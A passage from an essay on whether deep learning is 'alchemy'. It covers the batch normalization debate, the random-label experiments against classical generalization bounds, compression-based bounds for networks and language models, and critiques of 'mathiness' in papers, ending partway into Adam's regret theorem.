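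*Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018) brought the dispute to a wider public in *Science* in May 2018. It distinguishes Rahimi's complaint from the difficulty of reproducing results and from the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how a particular system reached its conclusion. Rahimi's concern was "an entire field that's become a black box" (quoted in Awesome Capital, 2018). François Chollet, then at Google, agreed with him about the habits this produces. He said that people gravitate towards "cargo-cult practices" and rely on "folklore and magic spells", meaning that they copy a step from a successful project without knowing whether it contributed to the success.

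### Under the streetlight

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, discussed LeCun's car keys analogy in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He agreed that someone who wants the keys should look where they fell. Even Jack Edmonds, who helped to define what counts as an efficient algorithm, had warned in his founding paper against letting a rigid criterion hold back practical algorithms. But for someone who wants to understand the terrain, Barak argued, it makes sense to start where the light is good and work outwards. He was also more relaxed about the word "alchemy", since he often compares cryptography before Claude Shannon to it when he teaches.

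Rahimi's two-layer linear network has no practical use, but it is simple enough that researchers can find out exactly why it stalls. They still have to test whether the explanation carries over to large networks, which are harder to analyze.

The two sides met again in February 2019, when the Institute for Advanced Study held a day of talks and a panel discussion called "Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?" LeCun still objected to the word "alchemy". According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing*, he introduced his talk by saying that Rahimi had confused alchemy with engineering science. But in his abstract, he granted that a theoretical foundation, "even if only conceptual", would greatly accelerate progress, though he warned that general theories have limited practical consequences.

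Several other speakers were closer to Rahimi's complaint. Zachary Lipton listed "experiments divorced from falsifiability" among the field's crises, though he thought the field was in other ways healthier than ever, with better tools and more room for newcomers. Joelle Pineau described how small changes in the set-up could undo a published result in deep reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. Shai Shalev-Shwartz proposed studying simpler substitutes for real networks and real data, which is Barak's approach. By then the disagreement between LeCun and Rahimi was smaller than the word "alchemy" had made it look. Both wanted invention to continue and understanding to improve, but LeCun expected understanding to follow in due course, while Rahimi thought researchers were neglecting work they could already do.

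### What batch normalization does

Batch normalization is a good test of Rahimi's charge because it was his main example and researchers have since studied it closely. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it at Google in *Batch Normalization* (2015). Networks usually train on small random batches of examples, and each unit inside the network produces one number per example. For each unit, batch normalization subtracts the average of these numbers from each one and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the four numbers become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Outputs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 would give the same result. The network then multiplies each normalized number by a learned scale, γ, and adds a learned shift, so that it can restore the original values if they were better.

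Batch normalization brought large practical gains. Ioffe and Szegedy's image network needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet. With batch normalization it needed 13.3 million, and with further changes, including a learning rate five times as high, only 2.1 million. The original network could not use that learning rate because its weights grew without limit. A group of six normalized networks reached an error of 4.82%, compared with 15.3% for the 2012 ImageNet winner on the same measure.

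Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gain from batch normalization to a reduction in internal covariate shift, which they defined as the change in the distribution of a network's internal signals as its weights change during training. Each layer learns from the output of the layers before it, so when those layers change, it has to adapt again. If normalization keeps the average and spread of the signals fixed, each layer can learn from steadier inputs.

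Ioffe and Szegedy's 2015 paper gave little evidence that batch normalization speeds up training by keeping the inputs to each layer steadier. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one "typical" unit, which varied less over the course of training with batch normalization than without it. Batch normalization fixes the average and spread of a signal, so it almost guarantees steadier signals by construction. The plot did not show that the steadiness made training faster, so Rahimi's questions about evidence were fair.

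### The experiments of 2018

About half a year after the talk, four MIT researchers responded with *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018), which cites the talk and thanks Rahimi and Recht for comments. Their main experiment was the simple kind Rahimi had wanted. They trained three versions of an image network: an ordinary one, one with batch normalization, and one with batch normalization and random noise added to the signals right after normalizing. The noise had a different average and spread at every training step, so the inputs to each layer kept shifting.

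The noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized network and much better than the ordinary one, although its signals were less stable than the ordinary network's. If steady inputs were the reason normalized networks train faster, it should have lost its advantage. The noisy network may have been able to train because each later normalization removes part of the noise, whereas the same noise stopped the ordinary network from training entirely. But its layers still received shifting inputs and learned quickly, so steady inputs don't explain the speed.

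Perhaps the average and spread were the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a definition closer to the idea of a layer that has to readjust. They calculated the gradient for one layer, updated all the layers before it, and calculated the gradient again. A large difference means that updating the earlier layers changed how this layer needed to adjust. By this measure, normalized networks had as much covariate shift as ordinary ones, or more. A normalized 25-layer linear network trained far better than the ordinary version, even though its two gradients were nearly unrelated and the ordinary version showed almost no shift.

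They argued that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient at one point remains reliable some distance away and training can take larger steps. When they moved along the gradient and measured how much it changed, normalized and ordinary networks differed by close to a factor of 100, especially early in training. They also proved that the squared gradient with respect to a layer's outputs is, after normalization, at most γ²/σ² times what it was before, minus two nonnegative terms. Here γ is batch normalization's scale parameter and σ is the standard deviation of those outputs. Since σ tends to be large in practice, the gradient tends to shrink.

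The theorem compares two networks that have identical weights at one moment and differ only in a single added normalization layer. It does not cover training, during which their weights would soon differ. The noise experiment is the stronger part of the paper, and it needed no theorem. Santurkar and colleagues also tried other ways of rescaling the signals, which worked about as well as batch normalization even though they did not keep the signals' distributions stable. They concluded that the success of batch normalization might be "somewhat serendipitous".

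### Explanations since then

The smoothness account soon had difficulties too. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) studied networks at the edge of stability, where the sharpness of the loss hovers around 2/η and η is the learning rate. They found no evidence that batch normalization makes the loss smoother along the training path when each step uses the whole dataset. Santurkar and colleagues may therefore have had part of the causation backwards. A network that tolerates a higher learning rate will settle at a lower sharpness, so the large steps could cause the smoothness instead of the smoothness permitting the large steps. But Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found this in training without random batches, whereas Santurkar and colleagues used random batches for their 2018 measurements on the image network.

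Another account starts from the fact that the scale of the weights feeding into a normalized unit doesn't affect its output. If all these weights double, the output stays the same, as in the example with 20, 40, 60 and 80, but the gradient halves. Since the weights are also twice as long, the same learning rate turns their direction by only a quarter as much. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) summarizes the research on this idea, in which the effective learning rate is the learning rate η divided by the squared length of the weights. Steps that are too large lengthen the weights, and longer weights make later steps smaller, so the network partly corrects a badly chosen learning rate. Ioffe and Szegedy had already noted in their 2015 paper that larger weights lead to smaller gradients, a few pages after the weaker explanation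 that became famous.

Neither account fully explains why normalized networks often do better on new data. In *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025) trained a standard image network with and without batch normalization until both versions classified over 99.9% of the training images correctly. On new images, the normalized version scored 86.0% and the other 79.4%. A better fit to the training data cannot explain the difference, but the normalized version's learning rate, which was ten times as high, may explain part of it. They write that there is "not yet a consensus" on how batch normalization works.

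Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, agrees that the mechanism "remains largely unexplained" and offers a theory based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a small change in its input. If each of ten layers can double a change, the whole network can multiply it by 1,024, and such a network can easily overfit. Than proves that normalization layers can reduce this constant exponentially if the signals vary a lot. But he proves only that networks without normalization can have enormous constants, not that training produces such networks. His basic formulas also leave out the learned scale, which could undo the reduction.

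Engineers moved on from batch normalization while theorists were working on it. Language models now mostly use layer normalization or a simpler version called RMSNorm, which rescale the signals for each fragment of text separately, without comparing examples within a batch. In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), Zhu, Chen, LeCun and colleagues plotted what layer normalization does to its inputs in trained networks. In the deeper layers, the plots were S-shaped. About 99% of the values lay in the nearly straight middle of the curve, and normalization squashed the few extreme ones.

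Zhu and colleagues then replaced the normalization layers with a fixed S-shaped function, tanh(αx), where α is a single learned number. The function calculates no averages or spreads. One image model's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 82.5%, and language models with 7 to 70 billion weights ended with almost exactly the same loss as before. When they removed the squashing and kept only α, the image models failed to train. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a similar function that does better than layer normalization on several kinds of data. So squashing extreme values seems to be a large part of what layer normalization contributes. The result does not settle the older question about Ioffe and Szegedy's batch normalization, because tanh(αx) did not replace it well in the image networks where batch normalization became standard. The learned α also followed the spread of the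 signals during training, so some normalization remained.

When researchers don't know why a component works, the effects of simplifying it are hard to predict. RMSNorm leaves out the step in layer normalization that subtracts the average. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) finds that this step had the unintended side effect of suppressing the weights' tendency to drift towards negative values. Networks with RMSNorm are therefore likely to show the drift. They still train well enough to be used in the leading language models, so not knowing about the side effect probably did little harm in this case.

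On this evidence, Rahimi was right in 2017 to question the accepted explanation of batch normalization, which almost nobody had tested, and LeCun was right that the technique was worth using anyway. The first real progress came within months, from controlled experiments of the kind Rahimi and Recht had asked for. Rahimi had told LeCun that the problem was one of pedagogy, and teaching has been slower to change. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still tells students that without batch normalization later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target", and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents it as the remedy for internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) also describes the shifting inputs, but attributes the higher learning rates to a better-behaved optimization problem.

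## Why did the standard mathematics fail to explain deep networks?

A year before the alchemy talk, Recht co-wrote *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which undermined the standard mathematical account of why learning works. He and his colleagues trained image networks on randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned those labels almost perfectly. Theorists had long explained a model's success on new data by limits on what it can fit. These networks seemed to have no such limits, yet they still did well on new images when trained on correct labels.

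### A guarantee for the worst case

The standard account relies on generalization bounds, theorems that limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The bound that grew out of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work has roughly this form, and holds with high probability over the choice of training examples:

test error ≤ training error + √(d/n)

Here n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension of the model class, Vapnik and Chervonenkis's measure of its capacity. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can split three points in every possible way. With 300 examples, the second term is then 0.1, so a line that misclassifies 5% of the training points will probably misclassify at most about 15% of new ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a version that also has a constant and a logarithm of n under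 the root, which make the term larger.

Training picks a model after looking at the data, so it favors models that do well by luck, as in the choice among 1,000 guessing rules. The bound therefore has to cover the worst case. It limits the gap for every model in the class at once, including models that training would never produce, and it holds for any source of examples.

This generality makes the theorem's guarantee weak for a large network. Zhang and colleagues' main network, a small version of Google's Inception design, had 1,649,402 weights and trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes. For networks like this, d is at least roughly the number of weights, and √(1,649,402/50,000) is about 5.7. The network made no errors on its training images, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 570% on new ones. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because no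 error rate can exceed 100%. The network's actual error rate on new images was about 14%. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would require 165 million images.

Theorists knew this, and many hoped that the real capacity was smaller than the number of weights suggested. The networks that training reaches in practice might form a much simpler class than the set of all possible networks. With a smaller d, the same theorem might give a useful number.

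### Random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested that hope by giving every training image a random class, so that the images contained no information about the labels. With the same settings, the same network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, where guessing gives 10%. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small factor.

Zhang and colleagues then altered the images instead of the labels. In one test they shuffled the pixels of each image in its own random order, and in another they replaced the images with pure noise. The networks fitted these too, and faster than they had fitted real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two images of noise differ more than two photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them different labels. When only some of the labels were random,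 the network again fitted the whole training set, and its error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. It evidently learned whatever pattern remained and memorized the rest.

The result also held on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% accuracy on randomly labeled training images, even though nobody had adjusted its settings for the task. Its accuracy on new images was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

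One remaining possible explanation was regularization, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, such as crops. If these techniques kept the networks simple, they should have prevented memorization. But the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay on. The one exception was a small version of the 2012 contest winner, which could not fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay on.

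Zhang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training on the true labels without any regularization. Accuracy on new images fell from 89.05% to 85.75% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.84% to 59.80% on ImageNet, where data augmentation alone brought it back to 72.95%. Even 59.80% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so the unregularized network had still learned much that applied to new images. They concluded that regularization can help but "is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good results on new data.

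They also proved that a network with only two layers can fit any labels on n images if it has 2n weights plus one for each pixel value in an image. With 1.65 million weights, such a network could fit any labels on more than 800,000 images, sixteen times as many as CIFAR-10 has for training.

### What the experiment rules out

The runs with true and random labels used the same network, training method and images. The network did well on new images after training on true labels, but no better than chance after training on random ones. So nothing the two runs had in common can explain the difference.

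This excludes VC dimension, which depends only on the class of models, and Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the models in a class can match random labels on a given set of inputs. The experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly, and the result is about 1, the highest possible value. Uniform stability fails too, because it does not depend on the labels. It measures how much replacing a single example could change the result of training in the worst case. Recht and his coauthor Moritz Hardt had used uniform stability in a bound they published the same year.

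*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the idea that training reaches only a small effective class of networks fails too. If the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, training and test error would have to be close for any labels. Test error is bound to be high with random labels, so training error would have been high as well, but it was nearly zero.

The experiment leaves open explanations that depend on the labels or on the particular weights that training finds. A network that has learned what ships look like may have smaller weights, or take less space to store, than one that has memorized 50,000 arbitrary answers, and a bound could use that difference. Gradient descent may also tend to find simple solutions when the data permit them. Zhang and colleagues showed that it does in linear models. If the weights start at zero, it finds the weight vector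 with the smallest length that fits the data. But they warned that length does not reliably predict test error. When they preprocessed images of handwritten digits before fitting such a model, the length rose from about 220 to 390, yet the test error halved.

A network can learn about images even when their labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that a network trained first on random labels can learn real ones more easily, because it has already picked up some of the structure of the images. Under other conditions, the first round of training hurt later learning.

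### The limits of uniform convergence

After 2016, theorists produced many bounds that depend on a network's final weights. These bounds typically multiply several measures of the weights' size, such as their distance from their starting values, and divide by √n and by the margin, which is the gap between the score for the right class and the next-best score. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked whether such bounds shrink as the training data grow, which others had mostly overlooked. A bound that explains networks' performance should shrink, because networks get better with more data.

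In one experiment, researchers trained five-layer networks on different numbers of handwritten digits, n, and stopped each when it classified 99% of its training examples by a wide margin. The test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, but the theoretical bounds on generalization error grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error dropped by more than 60% while the bounds became at least 4.8 times as large. The weights moved farther from their starting values when there were more examples to fit, and this outweighed the division by √n in the bounds. These networks updated their weights after each example, and the problem was less severe with larger batches, but a correct explanation should not depend on the batch size in this way.

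Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, the method of proof that all these bounds share. Such a proof shows that, for nearly all training sets, training error is close to true error for every model in a class at once. The usual way to improve the bound is to shrink the class. They shrank it as far as possible, to only the models that the training procedure produces, and constructed cases in which the bound is still vacuous.

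In the simplest case, each input has a short part, the signal, that reveals its class and a very long part that is random noise. A linear classifier trained with one step of gradient descent learns the signal, but it also stores the sum of all the noise in the training set. With the values that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the signal adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and the classifier is correct whenever the total is positive. On a training example, the stored noise includes the example's own noise and adds about 32, for a total of 36. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the stored noise and adds almost nothing, so the total stays near 4 and the classifier is right about nearly all new examples.

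Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the stored noise's contribution to −32 and the total to −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. This reversed dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound may ignore a small fraction of unlucky datasets, but it must ignore the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. The bound must therefore cover a case where a classifier's true error is almost zero and its error on the dataset is 100%, so the bound cannot be much smaller than 1.

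A real network behaved the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter trained it to tell which of two spheres a point lay on, in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its error on new points fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified every moved point, even after training on 60,000 points. Its boundary ran between the spheres in most places but bulged around each training point. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale and complicated on a very small one.

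That remains a conjecture, since both cases are artificial. The proof also depends on the bound being two-sided. In the bad case, the classifier does worse on the dataset than in general, which is the opposite of overfitting and harmless. The argument might not apply to a bound that limited only the harmful direction, but Nagarajan and Kolter say that existing techniques are hard to make purely one-sided. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay. Their result also does not contradict the older theorem that a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, that theorem does not ensure that uniform convergence can explain one algorithm's success on one kind of data.

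### Bounds that favor simple models

Another family of bounds, from the 1980s and 1990s, does not treat all models in a class alike. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives each model h a weight P(h), called a prior, so that the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The short proof starts from a standard inequality that limits the chance that a single fixed model looks much better on n examples than it is. The theorist allows each model h a gap between its measured and true performance, just wide enough to limit the chance of exceeding it to δ × P(h). The chance that any model exceeds its gap is at most the sum of these limits, which is at most δ. If every model has the same prior, this becomes the textbook bound for a finite class, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt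 Occam's razor* (2023) notes. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single models to probability distributions over models.

A natural choice of prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit needed to store it. The penalty then depends on the size of the compressed file rather than the number of weights. The Inception network, stored without compression at 32 bits per weight, would get a penalty of about 19, worse than before. With 50,000 images, the file has to be smaller than 18 kilobytes for the penalty to fall below 1, and only about 180 bytes for a penalty of 0.1. PAC-Bayes versions of the bound are less demanding, but the model still has to shrink enormously.

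Researchers have found that trained networks do shrink that much. Wilson, of New York University, reports that he and colleagues proved in 2022 that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability. He also cites a 2017 bound by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy that was informative for networks trained on real handwritten digits and vacuous for networks trained on noisy ones. Zhang and colleagues later proposed that a good measure of generalization should pass this test, giving different results for natural and randomized data.

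Bounds of this kind often apply to the compressed network and not to the original. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that they can therefore fail to explain why the original generalizes. Deleting the stored noise from their linear classifier would give it an excellent bound but make it a different classifier, and they proved that no uniform bound could carry over to the original. They also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in their examples. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that a network's compressibility is itself informative. His reply is reasonable for practical purposes, but the theorem does not explain why the two networks perform similarly, which researchers know only from experiments.

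### Are deep networks unusual?

Wilson goes further and argues that deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalization. He argues that a flexible model can avoid overfitting by preferring simple solutions when they fit, though in his view people had assumed that it must be unable to fit noise. His example is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that gets steeper for higher powers. Given data with a simple pattern, it uses mainly the low powers and predicts well. Given pure noise, it uses the high powers and passes through every point. Polynomials are well understood, yet this one reproduces the puzzle of the random labels. Gaussian processes, a classical statistical method, also reproduce Zhang and colleagues' results with partly random labels on CIFAR-10.

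Wilson treats double descent the same way. As a model gets more weights, its test error often falls and then rises as the model begins to overfit. Once the model has enough weights to fit the training data exactly, adding more may lower the error again. The textbook account includes only the first fall and the rise. A 2019 paper by Mikhail Belkin and others made the second fall famous among machine learning researchers, but Wilson traces it to physicists' work on perceptrons in 1989, and LeCun co-wrote another early paper on it in 1991.

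A small linear model shows how extra weights can help. Suppose the right output is always 0, but the only training example has an input of 0.1 and is wrongly labeled 1. A model with one weight can fit this example only if the weight is 10, so it predicts 10 for an input of 1. Now add a second input, which equals 1 in the training example. Many pairs of weights fit, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the pair with the smallest norm, about 0.1 and 0.99. When both inputs are 1, this model predicts about 1.1, so the wrong label distorts its other predictions much less. Test error peaks when a model has just enough weights to fit the data, because then only one set of weights fits.

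Wilson argues convincingly that these phenomena are not unique to deep networks and do not contradict all earlier theory, but his explanation of deep networks is less convincing. In the polynomial example, a person wrote down the penalty that favors low powers, but nobody wrote down a preference for compressible solutions in a neural network. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, so training is likely to find one. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a set fit the training data. These networks did about as well on new data as ones trained by gradient descent. But he calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger networks have the stronger preference for simplicity, and he lists other features of deep networks that remain poorly understood, such as how they learn useful representations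 of their inputs.

### Bounds for language models

Theorists have since extended these bounds to very large models. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) proved the first informative ones for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion weights, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They had to compress the models so severely that the compressed models wrote poor text, as Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) concede in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. The 2024 paper counts single tokens as data points, where the earlier one counted whole documents. This makes n much larger, so milder compression suffices, and the bounds cover models in practical use with up to 70 billion weights.

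*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives typical numbers for a bound on test loss. The models train on about 20 tokens per weight and need about 3 bits to store each weight. Their training loss is around 2, which is about as uncertain as a choice among 7 equally likely tokens. The bound allows the test loss to be at most 1.8 higher, and a loss of 3.8 corresponds to a choice among 45 tokens. This is informative, since it is well below the loss of about 11 from guessing blindly among 50,000 tokens. But the 1.8 is much larger than the real gap between training and test loss, which is very small in such models. The bound improves as models get larger, as does their real performance.

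It is less surprising that these language models do not simply memorize, because they have 20 training tokens for every weight, whereas the image networks of 2016 had 33 weights for every training image. The bound still depends on the models taking few bits to store, and Finzi and colleagues say that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low." The bound also covers only next-token prediction in contexts like those in the training text, not the quality of whole answers.

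The tightest recent result concerns a later stage of training, in which a language model practices on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) use a bound that depends on the final model and not on how it was found. They train a model in the normal way, teach a second copy to imitate it while changing as few as one adjustable number, and then round off the changes. The changes take up 14,796 times less space than in the normal version, and the copy keeps 84–97% of its accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is within 6–11% of what the copy achieves in mathematics, programming and two other areas. But the bound penalizes only the changes, because the original language model existed before the practice problems were introduced, so the theorem assumes what the model learned in pretraining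 without explaining it.

Testing a network on examples it has never seen is a much easier way to find out how well it works, if that is all one wants to know. Training did not use those examples to choose the model, so the calculation need not allow for the worst case or include a penalty for complexity. For the 10,000 held-out images of CIFAR-10, the same inequality guarantees with 95% probability that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) confirms that the best bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than such estimates. The bounds are therefore useful mainly for what they explain, and should be judged on that basis.

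### Did one paper kill the theory?

The title of Lawrence Chan's *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) refers to the random-label experiments. By "deep learning theory" he means the attempt to derive bounds that would explain how neural networks behave in practice. He entered the field as a student in early 2016 and remembers cautious optimism that someone would soon find the sense in which trained networks are simple. He says the experiments shattered that optimism, although he admits that "killed" is something of an exaggeration and that the field was not very healthy to begin with. In a sequel, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), he calls Nagarajan and Kolter's paper the final nail in the coffin.

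His verdict is right about bounds that depend only on the class of models. Those bounds were already vacuous for any network of useful size, and the random-label results showed that no better measure of the class would make them useful. Zhao (2026) still devotes a chapter to such bounds in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book-length survey of the theory, but warns that they can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their data exactly. Chan's claim that regularization hardly affected accuracy on new images is fair for CIFAR-10 but overstated for ImageNet, where regularization made a difference of 18 percentage points.

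The verdict is too broad for bounds that depend on the trained network. Work on these grew quickly after 2016, and within months Dziugaite and Roy published their informative PAC-Bayes bound for networks with many more weights than training examples. Chan writes that "we still don't have" results that explain generalization, and a reader replied by recommending Wilson's paper. Both have a point. There are now true and informative bounds for networks that people use, which few would have expected in 2016. They show that a network which fits its data and compresses well will do well on new data. But Chan is asking why training on real data so reliably produces networks that compress well, and neither Wilson nor Finzi and colleagues claim to have explained that.

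Within days Chan softened his view of theory in general. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026), he credits the study of infinitely wide networks with cumulative progress and predictions that experiments confirmed. He still calls both papers "genuinely damning" for the older PAC-Bayes and uniform convergence approaches. That seems fair for uniform convergence, but it holds for PAC-Bayes only in the artificial cases that Nagarajan and Kolter constructed, because the random-label experiment is not evidence against a bound that has different values for learning and memorizing.

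## When does mathematics in a paper hide trial and error?

Theorists who prove generalization bounds are trying to explain why networks work, but a theorem in an applied paper may have a much looser connection to the results. A researcher might build a method, tune it, find that it beats competing methods, and then add a proof about a simpler problem. If readers attribute the method's success to the proof when it came from testing, the mathematics has hidden the trial and error. Critics call this "mathiness", a word they borrowed from economics.

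### Romer's charge against economists

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, Paul Romer (2015) accused several prominent colleagues of using mathematics to protect a position instead of testing it. He argued that in good theory, each word is closely tied to a symbol, and each symbol to something people can observe. He admired Robert Solow's 1956 growth theory, in which "capital" is a variable in the equations and stands for machines and buildings that statisticians can count. Mathiness also mixes words and symbols, but "leaves ample room for slippage" between them.

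One of Romer's examples is a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, who added an input to production called "location". Location has no unit of measurement, and they assert without explanation that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether an extra retiree of 70 adds as much location as an extra child of five. The equations cannot settle this because nobody has said what "location" refers to.

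Another example involves a real mathematical result. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll built a model in which growth settles at a positive rate if knowledge has no upper limit from the start. That assumption is hard to justify, so they offered an alternative they called "observationally equivalent", in which knowledge starts out limited and new knowledge arrives extremely rarely. Romer replied that the result depends on the order of two limits. For any fixed rate of arrival, growth eventually reaches the same positive rate, but at any fixed date, growth falls to zero as arrivals become rarer. Every measurement happens at some date, so an observer could tell the two economies apart. Romer says he told Lucas and Moll about this before they published the claim.

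Romer had a stake in the argument because the papers he attacked opposed the kind of growth model he had developed. The label is also easy to reverse. Romer had used a paper by Per Krusell and Tony Smith to criticize the theory in work by Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman. Brad DeLong answered, in Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, that Krusell and Smith were the ones guilty of mathiness.

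Romer did not count a mistake in a proof as mathiness. He had found one in another paper by Lucas and wrote that such oversights are "distressingly easy" to make. He was more worried that no colleague, referee or editor had noticed the mistake. He argued that if readers cannot easily tell theory from mathiness, they will stop checking either, and authors will stop doing the hard work that real theory takes.

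### Three forms in machine learning

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) brought the word "mathiness" into machine learning. The paper was written for a debate workshop at ICML, one of the field's main conferences, and lists mathiness among four bad habits. Another is speculation presented as explanation, and its example is the "internal covariate shift" of the batch normalization paper. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him, early in his doctorate, that a paper needed more equations. The colleague did not approve of this but thought reviewers would take the equations as a sign of depth.

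A spurious theorem, in their terms, may be correct, but it lends authority to experimental results without supporting the paper's main claims. Jacob Steinhardt cites his own 2015 paper with Percy Liang, which discusses "staged strong Doeblin chains". He now says that the discussion had little relevance to the proposed algorithm but might have given readers a sense of theoretical depth.

Other papers make claims that are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that training is difficult mainly because of saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, rather than local minima, which are valleys other than the deepest one. As part of their evidence, they cited a physics paper on random landscapes and wrote that in high dimensions all local minima "are likely to have an error very close to that of the global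 minimum". They stated no theorem that a reader could check, although the claim sounds like one. It could mean that the gap shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, or only that the gap is small for typical values. Lipton and Steinhardt think it is partly the second, a numerical finding. The difference matters to someone who wants to train a much larger network, because only the first reading implies that the gap will keep shrinking. Lipton and Steinhardt add that Dauphin and colleagues stated their broader point, that minima tend to have lower loss than saddle points, more clearly and tested it.

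Lipton and Steinhardt also object to citing theorems of doubtful relevance in passing, especially the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, it shows that if all ways of labeling examples are equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on examples they have not seen. A new picture is a cat in half of all possible labelings and a dog in the other half, so any guess is right half the time. Authors often cite the theorem to justify a method that has no guarantee. But photographs are not labeled at random, and the theorem does not rule out guarantees for narrower sets of problems, such as the logical formulas that Valiant proved learnable.

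For contrast, they praise a 2013 paper by Léon Bottou and colleagues on counterfactual reasoning, which means estimating what would have happened if someone had changed a working system, such as one that places advertisements. They say the paper uses a lot of mathematics but connects it clearly to practical problems. They also write that they have fallen into all four habits and probably will again. They took their bad examples from their own work and that of established researchers, because students would have had more to lose and less chance to reply.

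A few chosen examples cannot show how common a fault is, and Lipton and Steinhardt admit that they are speculating when they call these habits a growing trend. They are less careful about spurious theorems, whose "ubiquity" they illustrate with only one paper, though that paper is very famous and its theorem turned out to be false.

### What the Adam paper claimed

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced what became the standard way to train neural networks. Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every weight. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, using two running averages. If g is the latest gradient for a weight w, it calculates

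m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − αm/√v

Here m is an average of recent gradients, v is an average of their squares, and α is the learning rate. The settings β₁ and β₂, which default to 0.9 and 0.999, control how slowly older gradients lose weight in the averages. Dividing by √v keeps the steps at a similar size whether the gradients are large or small. The full method also adds a tiny constant to √v and corrects for both averages starting at zero.

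The theorem covers a setting in which the algorithm picks its weights at each step before it receives that step's loss function. Its regret after T steps is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's regret grows no faster than √T. The average regret per step would then shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, so in the long run Adam would do as well on average as the best fixed weights.

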